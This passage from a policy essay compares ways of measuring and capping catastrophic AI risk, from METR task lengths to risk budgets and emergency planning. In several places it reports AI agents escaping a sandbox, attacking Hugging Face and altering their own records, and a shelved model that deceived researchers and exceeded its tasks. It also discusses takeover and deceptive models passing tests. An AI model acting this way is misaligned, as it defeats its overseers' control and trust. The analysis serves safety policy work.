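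### What degrees of warming do for policy

Temperature is useful to climate planners in four ways:

- They can add up contributions. According to the IPCC, every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, whoever emits it. A policy that avoids 10 billion tonnes prevents about 0.0045°C, whether it replaces coal plants or petrol cars.
- They can rank partial successes. Warming of 2.6°C is better than 2.8°C, even though both miss the Paris target.
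- They can link each level to expected harm, such as the share of coral reefs lost.
- They can check the result. The World Meteorological Organization combined six datasets and put 2024 at 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels, give or take 0.13°C.

A single number also has drawbacks. The essay *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls how the 1.5°C target turned into a cliff edge in many people's minds. Climate science never supported that. It points to many separate thresholds at different temperatures, some of which would play out over a decade and others over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost, and switched to saying that every fraction of a degree matters. (The Paris target refers to a long-term average, so one hot year did not break it.)

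Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* calls such targets "rallying cries" and predicts that any specific goal for AI will be just as arbitrary. Arbitrary targets can still be useful because campaigners can hold governments to them. But a government that chose one for AI should say from the start that the target does not mark the point where danger begins or ends.

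### Scales that grade events afterwards

Nuclear regulators grade accidents on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at level 7, and Three Mile Island is at level 5. Grading takes time. Japan first put Fukushima at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month after the tsunami.

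The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has similar categories for AI. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident involves death or similarly grave harm, and an AI disaster disrupts a whole community and may exceed its ability to cope. The OECD also defines AI hazards, events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

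These categories help people count and compare past events, but a clean record may reflect good luck. The July attack on Hugging Face would rank low by damage, although a more capable group of agents might have caused a catastrophe. The nuclear scale handles this problem better because an event that releases no radiation can still reach level 3 if it leaves few working safeguards between the fault and an accident. An AI scale could use the same rule, which would rank the July attack higher because the agents escaped their sandbox and OpenAI took days to notice.

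Astronomers use the Torino scale to rate the danger from an asteroid from 0 to 10, based on its chance of hitting Earth and the energy of the impact. In early 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, and its estimated chance of impact peaked at about 3 percent. Within weeks, more observations of its orbit brought the rating down to 0. AI planners would like a similar scale, but they have nothing like an orbit from which to calculate the odds.

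### Computing power and capability

The computation used to train a model is the easiest thing to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Auditors can check how much computation was used from the number of chips and how long they ran, at least in data centres they know about.

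Training computation becomes a less reliable measure of danger as training methods improve. At the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about a ninth of that in two years, which puts it below the California threshold though it is no less dangerous. Training computation also doesn't account for what people do with a model afterwards, such as running thousands of copies together.

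Capability indices measure what models can do. Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests into one score. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could use this index to decide how tightly to limit companies' computing power. They would include some private tests, so that companies could not train their models on the questions.

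A model's capability is different from the harm it causes, and Chin (2025) separates the two in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. A model's ability to help make biological weapons is the hazard, the release of a pathogen is the event, and the deaths are the consequence. The same ability could help medical researchers, and safeguards or defenders may stop an attacker before anything happens. OpenAI's safeguards, for example, make its models far less likely to break into infrastructure but would hardly change their capability scores.

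### METR's task lengths

The "time horizon" is the best-known measure of AI capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

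The measure caught on partly because its unit is easy to understand. But by early 2026 it included too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and the human times for the rest were guesses. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

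The results also depend on how analysts process them. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR's measure is therefore better for tracking how fast capability is growing than for determining whether a model has reached a particular level.

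Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR published a new version in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new version has longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also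 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are still improving exponentially at some work that a computer can check, but are weaker at work that needs judgment.

That difference may be large in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because real research is messier than a test. But a regulator who relied on test scores could greatly overestimate how much research AI was doing, and using the companies' own figures instead would require trusting the companies.

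### Probability of catastrophe

A probability of catastrophe, per month or in total, is much closer to what planners want to know. They can add up monthly hazard rates, multiply the result by the expected harm and compare policies, but the probabilities are hard to check.

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a month, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and a year passes without one. The chance of a year without catastrophe was about 89 percent if the first forecaster was right and about 99 percent if the second was. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should now think there is a 53 percent chance that the second is right. A year of evidence has barely helped to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of ten. If the forecasts are about existential catastrophe, people can only ever observe that it hasn't happened yet.

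Researchers could score the same forecasters on smaller events, such as cyberattacks that cost $1 billion. That would reveal some bad forecasters, but skill at predicting cyberattacks might not carry over to predicting how a superintelligence would behave.

### Thresholds of deaths and damage

Lawmakers often define the harm instead of using probabilities. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

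A definition like this works for deciding which risks companies must assess and report. But as a measure of success, it has only two values, so a disaster that injures 51 people counts the same as one that kills 51 million. It also leaves out damage spread over many incidents. A hundred thefts of $50 million each would total $5 billion, but none would reach the threshold.

Other definitions of catastrophe have much higher thresholds. The Delphi study's was a million deaths or $100 billion, and Chin gives several million deaths as an example. The definitions also weigh damage against deaths differently. SB 53 equates $20 million of damage with one death or serious injury, while the Delphi study's threshold equates $100,000 with one death. Two analysts who agree on how likely and how harmful every possible disaster is could therefore report very different risks of "catastrophe" because they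 define it differently.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the likelihood and severity of possible accidents. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for AI developed at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Assessors describe how each of a model's capabilities, its knowledge and its access to the outside world could lead to harm, then rate every scenario on two scales.

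The severity scale has six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Most levels treat $10 million of damage as equivalent to one death. (The fourth level's $40 billion looks like a misprint for $400 billion.) Most steps on the likelihood scale are a factor of ten, because nobody can justify more precise figures for events that have never happened. A standard table turns each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

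For example, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 5 percent chance that someone would then misuse it, and a 10 percent chance that the misuse would kill 40,000 people. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.45 percent, or about 1 in 220, which makes the risk level 6. If better safeguards made misuse ten times less likely, the level would fall to 5. Assessors have to write down their evidence and assumptions at each step, so a critic can see which number to dispute.

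This is the most complete of the candidates, but it handles the worst risks badly. In the most severe band, the table gives the top risk level, 9, to any probability of 1 percent or more. A slowdown that reduced the chance of 500 million deaths from 75 to 2 percent would leave the rating unchanged. The summary for each part of the assessment also reports only the highest-rated scenario, so removing the second-worst danger would not change it. The full list of scenarios, which assessors also publish, would show both improvements. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may not reach exactly the same results, and that rare events give little opportunity to check those results.

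| Measure | Adds up contributions | Ranks partial success | Linked to harm | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of warming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training computation | Yes | Roughly | Weakly | Yes, in known data centres |
| Capability index | No | For capability only | Weakly | Mostly |
| METR's task length | No | For capability only | Weakly | Less so for the strongest models |
| Probability of catastrophe | Yes, as a hazard rate | Yes | Yes, if the event is well defined | Barely |
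| Threshold of deaths or damage | No | No | Yes | Only afterwards |
| Incident scale | By counting incidents | Only afterwards | Yes | Only afterwards |
| Severity and likelihood bands | Poorly | In large steps | Yes | Reasoning only |

### Is AI catastrophe all-or-nothing?

Some people would say that AI risk has no graded measure because AI either takes over or doesn't. Partial mitigation can then only change the odds of a takeover, whereas it can also reduce the damage if AI disasters vary in size.

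Second Thoughts argues that most AI risks are gradual. Each increase in capability may bring somewhat more spam, job losses and automated crime. The exception is the point at which AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point is, and a sudden leap in capability might push AI past it before anyone noticed.

The argument for all-or-nothing outcomes is strongest for a superintelligence with goals of its own. If it could overpower every government, it would have little reason to stop halfway, and people would have no way to recover afterwards. Until then, it might behave well and avoid any takeover attempt it expected to fail, in which case there would be few medium-sized disasters.

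But the July agents attacked Hugging Face before they were certain to succeed. They had limited skill, and people stopped them. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and others that could do any amount of damage. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't withstand the next shock. Even a takeover could happen in stages, and governments might be able to stop it early.

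A slowdown that halves the chance of catastrophe halves the expected harm, whether outcomes form a range or the only possible catastrophe kills everyone. A defence that halves the deaths in each catastrophe does just as well in the first case but achieves nothing in the second.

People who expect a range of outcomes may still have good reason to concentrate on the worst. Suppose AI disasters come in six sizes, each ten times as deadly as the one before. If each size is a third as likely as the one before, the largest accounts for about 70 percent of expected deaths. If each is a thirtieth as likely, the smallest accounts for about two thirds. So the disagreement is partly about how quickly the probability falls as disasters get bigger.

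Both sides are probably right about different dangers. Cyberattacks and engineered pandemics vary in size, while a takeover by a superintelligence would be close to all-or-nothing. A useful scale should therefore measure existential catastrophe separately, so that progress in preventing smaller disasters can't hide a lack of progress in preventing extinction.

### Decisions that are harder without a measure

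People tend to describe policies as "paused" or "not paused" when they lack a better scale, but policies with the same label can reduce risk by very different amounts. Gan's four policies would all count as slowdowns, since each delayed some level of capability by up to about a year. At the same rate of learning, though, they lowered the risk by 7 to 59 percentage points.

Triggers are also open to dispute. Suppose a law required a pause once a model could do tasks that take people 24 hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, half the limit, but the confidence interval ran from less than a quarter of the limit to almost three times the limit. Competent statisticians working for the regulator and the company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the law required a pause.

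Without a measure, governments will find it hard to judge how much more effort is worthwhile. At Gan's fitted learning rate, the first month of a pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers the risk from 75 to about 72 percent. If safety research reduced hazard only a quarter as fast, the same month would lower the risk by only 0.7 percentage points. If a catastrophe caused a loss of $10 trillion, the month would be worth about $300 billion in the first case and $70 billion in the second. A government can't tell which figure is closer, so it can't tell whether a pause that costs the economy $150 billion a month is good value.

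Outsiders also can't easily check whether a slowdown is working. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. A regulator enforcing a slowdown would need this kind of figure. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. It also noted that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

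### A severity table for a one-year pause

Until somebody finds a better measure, planners could use a short table of severity bands, with a range of probabilities for each band and the evidence behind each end of the range. This is in the spirit of Wisakanto and colleagues, who prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Suppose every American frontier company stops building stronger models for 12 months from January 2027. The companies keep selling their existing models and continue their safety research, and the government adds no other safeguards. The table covers 2027 through 2031.

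The lowest band starts at SB 53's threshold. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 each did more than $1 billion of damage, so software failures this large happen about once every three years. The chance of at least one AI-related failure this large in the next five years is about 15 percent if AI plays a material part in a tenth of them, and 57 percent if it does in half.

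For recoverable catastrophes, the low end comes from a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study in which biosecurity experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent once AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. A model had already reached that level on one test in 2025. The difference, about 1.2 points a year, is the risk AI adds, which gives a low end of 6 percent over five years. The high end is the Delphi experts' estimate of 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks without new safeguards.

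Existential catastrophe has by far the widest range. The low end, 0.35 percent, is the highest estimate from the earlier forecasting tournaments for an AI catastrophe by 2030 that kills some 800 million people. The high end is about 67 percent. This is the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent at full speed, reduced by a year's pause in which safety research works at a quarter of Gan's fitted rate.

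| Severity band | Chance of at least one in five years | Basis for the low end | Basis for the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious: 50 to 100,000 deaths, or $1 billion to $100 billion in damage | 15–57% | AI contributes to a tenth of large software failures | AI contributes to half of them |
| Catastrophic but recoverable: more than 100,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 6–21% | Biosecurity experts' forecast | Delphi experts, business as usual |
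| Existential: extinction or permanent loss of control | 0.35–67% | Forecasting tournaments | AI Futures Project's estimate, adjusted with Gan's model |

The true risk could lie outside these ranges, which are not confidence intervals. The tournament forecasters, for instance, gave their estimates before the July attack. The table is still more informative than the word "paused". The serious band would be about the same without a pause, because its risk comes mainly from models already in use. The pause also does little directly to lower the middle band. The biosecurity experts thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and strengthening safeguards on AI models would cut the yearly risk from 1.5 to 0.4 percent. AI's share would then be about 0.5 percent over five years. The Delphi experts' figure falls to 12 percent with pragmatic mitigation, so adding such measures might lower the band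 from 6–21 to 0.5–12 percent. The pause matters most for existential risk, where it lowers the high end from 75 to 67 percent, or to 40 percent if research works at Gan's fitted rate.

Planners can also test parts of the table as time passes. Even at the top of the serious range, the chance of two AI-related failures above $1 billion in the same year is only about 1 percent, so two in 2027 would be strong evidence that the range was too low. For the middle band, officials could check whether DNA suppliers screen every order and whether outside testers can still get past the models' safeguards.

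The best available evidence on existential risk would come from checking whether safety methods developed on weaker models still work on stronger ones, and whether agents still tamper with their own records, as they did in July. Good results should narrow the range only slowly, because a deceptive model might recognise that it is being tested. Officials should publish the ranges, and the results that would change them, before the pause begins, so that nobody can easily adjust them later to make the pause look successful.

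## Decide how much remaining risk is tolerable

A severity table shows roughly how much risk a slowdown leaves, but someone still has to decide whether that is too much. Safety regulators usually either set a numerical limit or require whoever creates the risk to keep reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit.

### Numerical limits and the British rule

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines the two. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It considers a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable".

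In 1949, the courts settled what that phrase means in a case about a miner killed when an underground road collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline to act only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s, HSE suggested that measures to protect the public should go ahead even if they cost twice as much as their benefits were worth where the risk was low, and up to ten times as much where it was high.

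Neither method is well suited to very large, rare losses. A limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people could die at once. An AI project with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would barely meet the British limit for the public. So would an industry that killed 800,000 people a year in scattered accidents worldwide, though humanity would survive those accidents.

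HSE's separate guideline for accidents with many victims says that one killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. If the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people could happen no more than once in 800 billion years. Nobody could show that an AI project met that standard, and HSE never meant its guideline to apply to catastrophes of that size. A government would have to set its limit for existential catastrophe directly.

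Nearly every safety measure would pass a test of reasonable practicability, so the test would give little help in deciding when to stop. American officials value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 a person, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). That is more than a year's economic output per person, and for 340 million Americans it comes to $34 trillion. At the same rate, lowering the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $34 billion, even without counting foreigners or future generations.

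People may not be willing to go that far. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. That loss was about a tenth of what the $10 million figure would have justified. The test also has to include the lives that faster AI development might save.

The two methods work better together. A limit prevents a company from arguing that a terrible risk is acceptable because reducing it would be impractical, and a company that meets the limit must still do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk further.

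### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project's example cap is 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Lifland and colleagues started from the 40 percent risk that they thought regulation could achieve while the United States stayed ahead of China, and spread it over three companies and the months of the takeoff period. They would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. They did not base the cap on how much risk people should tolerate, so it is closer to an estimate of what is feasible for one country acting alone.

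A limit of 1 percent risk per company per month still allows a large total risk, because the risk compounds. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month for a year, there are 36 separate risks, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30 percent. The table gives the total for other cases, assuming that the companies' risks are independent and that each stays exactly at the limit.

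| Companies | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 78% |

With three companies, the total risk reaches roughly the intended 40 percent after 18 months, the length of the takeoff period at full speed. But a cap is supposed to slow companies down, and if it stretched the takeoff period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total of 60 percent. To hold the total at 40 percent, the cap would have to fall to about 0.57 percent a month per company. New companies would also raise the total, even if they all obeyed the law.

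A government could avoid both problems by setting a single risk budget for the whole industry over the whole period. A total risk of 10 percent, for example, allows a cumulative hazard of 0.105, which regulators could divide among companies and months. If a company used less than its share in one month, more would be left for later, when the models are more dangerous.

Lifland and colleagues call their own example, a risk of 1 percent a month, "enormously high". It is about 14,000 times the hourly risk allowed by American aviation rules, which limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, and the loss would be far worse than a plane crash. Yet Lifland and colleagues think even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to achieve, because AI would be changing so fast. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected,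 or for a model caught seeking unmonitored access to the data centre. Assessors would also have to believe that managers would follow those plans.

The proposal takes a weighted average of several assessors' risk estimates. Averaging prevents one eccentric assessor from deciding the outcome, but it can hide a serious warning. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.3 and 2.6 percent, the average is exactly 1 percent and the company passes. A regulator should at least investigate why the third estimate is so high. A monthly test may also fail to account for research that would only help later, since a company could keep this month's risk low without learning how to align the next generation of models.

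### Promising both safety and speed

A government that adopts a cap will probably also want to promise that the country won't fall too far behind its rivals. Gan works out when it can keep both promises. The cap limits the combined hazard rate of three companies to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each company. The promise about rivals means that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Under both limits, the takeoff period can last at most 30 months.

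Without protection, the strongest model in Gan's scenario would have a state hazard (the danger from merely having it in use) of 2.82 a month, which implies a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. Safety research has to reduce that hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings, to get below the ceiling.

The fastest way to learn is to devote all computing power to safety research. This is 20 times the usual share, but diminishing returns make learning only 2.74 times as fast. At the fitted rate from the earlier example, in which a month of ordinary research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard, each halving of that hazard would take 2.9 months. All 5.8 halvings would take 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 available.

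If research were less productive, learning would take longer. At 0.57 of the fitted productivity (17.2/30), it would take the full 30 months. Below that, no rule would make it possible to keep both promises.

Even 0.57 is too optimistic in practice, because it leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan therefore constructs a policy that includes both safety research and model building. For the first year, companies use all their computing power for safety research. They then follow the original development path a year late, when it takes only an eighth of their computing power, and use the rest for safety research. The policy needs one extra halving to offset the step hazard of advancing to stronger models, and it meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Nobody knows whether a suitable policy exists between 0.57 and 0.69.

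The ceiling alone allows a high total risk. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, the total risk would be 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or 77.2 percent, slightly more than the 75 percent risk of going at full speed. In the simulation, Gan's policy leaves a total risk of 8 percent at the 0.69 bound, because the hazard rate stays far below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end. The total is low because of the year of safety research and the computing power that continues to go to safety afterwards, so a law that contained only the ceiling would not guarantee the same result.

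This protection would leave customers without AI services from these companies for 30 months. Gan estimates the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of services, which is modest only because later services are so much more valuable. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, a less strict version would need 7.5 months of pure safety research and would lose 4.1 percent. It would leave an 8 percent risk, compared with 2 percent under the stricter version at that productivity.

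No government can be sure of this yet. If early lessons lost half their protective effect over the takeoff period, the policy would need research to be more productive than the fitted value. In another simulation, companies slowed down whenever they reached the ceiling. They fell 25 months behind when research was half as productive as the fitted value, and 52 months behind when it was a quarter as productive. A government that makes both promises should therefore say in advance which one it will break if research is less productive than expected.

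### How companies and the European Union decide

The rules that companies follow today are not based on such a calculation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which explains how they manage those risks. The code, published in July 2025, requires each company to define levels of risk, mainly by what its models can do, and to leave a margin for error. The company may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, so each company chooses how strict its standard is.

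Most AI companies are vague about how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. No company stated the highest probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it.

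Commitments to pause scored little better. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI got the top score of only 50 percent. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a model no worse than a competitor's might not count. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

These scores measure what companies wrote in 2025, not how well they behaved, and the grading involved judgment. SaferAI, which did the study, had helped write the framework that came third. But the vagueness matters more as governments start to enforce the frameworks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less.

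Anthropic has since weakened its commitment to pause. In its first policy, in 2023, the company promised to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It promises to delay highly capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The company says it made the change because less careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone.

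That is a serious argument, and weighing benefits against risks resembles the British rule. But the British rule is stricter in two ways. An employer must keep adding protection until the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and can't excuse a dangerous mine by pointing to a worse one nearby. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, whatever its competitors are doing. If comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report.

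Companies increasingly plan to justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers use the term without following much of the practice. Developers tend to write their safety cases after a model is finished, and to argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers run tests too, such as firing birds at engines, but their safety cases also draw on decisions they made throughout the design. The paper recommends that AI developers start the argument before training, when they could still choose a safer design.

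This criticism is especially relevant to a halt that lasts until development is proven safe. If officials accepted clean test results as proof, a model that recognised the tests could pass them and end the halt. A safety case also can't determine how safe is safe enough. Someone has to set that level before the company begins its argument, or the company may choose a level its model already meets.

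### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's own safety standard can lead it to withhold a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

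OpenAI gave up a finished product that it could have sold, which is better evidence of restraint than a written promise. But it also set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself. If it had released the model, outsiders would have had no agreed limit to use in showing that the decision was wrong.

The same month, OpenAI broadly released the earlier Astra model despite its "critical" cyber abilities, relying on access limits. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development at critical thresholds. There may be a good reason to treat the two models differently, since access limits are more useful against human attackers than against a model that deceives its own developers. A published limit on the remaining risk would have let outsiders check whether both decisions met the same standard.

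Shelving a model also does less than halting development, since the company could still use it internally or train a successor.

### Who may accept the risk

Britain's risk limit for the public is ten times as strict as its limit for workers, partly because workers have some choice about their jobs and are paid for them. Most people endangered by frontier AI have made no such choice. Stelling and colleagues found that almost all companies scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input about how much risk to accept. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the scaling policy normally make the final decision.

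Asking everyone for consent would not solve the problem. In Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, each patient can refuse without denying the operation to anyone else, but a decision to launch superintelligence covers everybody. Someone dying of cancer might accept a 10 percent risk of extinction for the chance of a cure, while a healthy person with young children might refuse. Waiting also imposes a risk on people who didn't choose it, because some will die of diseases that AI might have cured.

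The two impositions are not quite equal, because a government can end a mistaken delay but nobody can reverse an extinction. The people who would have been born later can't consent either, and they would never get to live. These are reasons to require more agreement for a dangerous launch than for another year of waiting, though they don't justify waiting forever.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that people may expose someone to a risk without that person's consent if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving arguably qualifies, since most people create the danger, accept it from others and benefit from the roads. To meet this standard, a frontier AI company would need to show that people who never buy its products would gain enough, perhaps through cheaper medicine, to make the risk worthwhile for them. It couldn't rely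 on compensating them afterwards if the catastrophe killed everyone.

Elected governments have a better claim than companies to make this decision, but their authority is also limited. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if Congress capped existential risk at 1 percent a month, it would be accepting that risk on behalf of the other 96 percent. Even a treaty between the United States and China would involve the governments of only about a fifth of humanity, and Chinese citizens could not vote out the leaders who signed it.

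A fairer process would separate the jobs that companies now combine. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, elected officials would set the limit, and each company would have to show that its risk was below the limit. Other governments could see the estimates and object before officials raised the limit. The limit would expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, so officials would have to defend it again in public with the latest evidence. It should cover the total risk from all companies over that period, so voters could see how much risk they were being asked to accept.

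## Prepare for the harm that may still come

Any limit above zero leaves some chance of a catastrophe, so a government that sets such a limit should also plan for the catastrophe. Planners first write scenarios and list the signs that each has begun. They then decide who will be in charge and with what legal powers, how responders will contain the danger and keep essential services running, and who will pay for recovery. By December 2026 several governments had parts of such a plan for AI, mostly borrowed from cybersecurity, but none appears to have published a complete one.

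### Scenarios and warning signs

Officials can start from several existing scenarios. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, considered a model that escapes human control, a foreign power that steals a powerful model's weights, and AI that helps someone make biological weapons. The research institute RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players act as the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rehearsed the response to an AI-related cyberattack with more than 50 specialists. These exercises are good practice for the first meeting in a crisis, but they can't show whether a hospital's backup generator will start or whether anyone at a cloud company will answer the emergency number at 3 a.m.

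British planners have official worst-case scenarios for cyberattacks on hospitals and the power grid, but AI is handled differently. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that the National Risk Register treats AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and that a separate AI register covers loss of control. A local emergency team that relies on the public National Risk Register therefore has no scenario for rehearsing its response to an escaped model.

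China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Guidelines issued that September sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped.

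The lack of agreed warning signs is a bigger gap. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which signs would best reveal it. AI companies' safety frameworks also had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

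Governments could start without waiting for that consensus. Communication between agents through a channel nobody gave them, alteration of records and unauthorised access to a company's computers are all observable, and each occurred in OpenAI's July tests. Any of them could trigger a phone call to a government duty officer within the hour. A false alarm would waste an hour of a few people's time, so the threshold for calling could be low. Shutting down a widely used model would need much stronger evidence.

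### Incident-reporting laws

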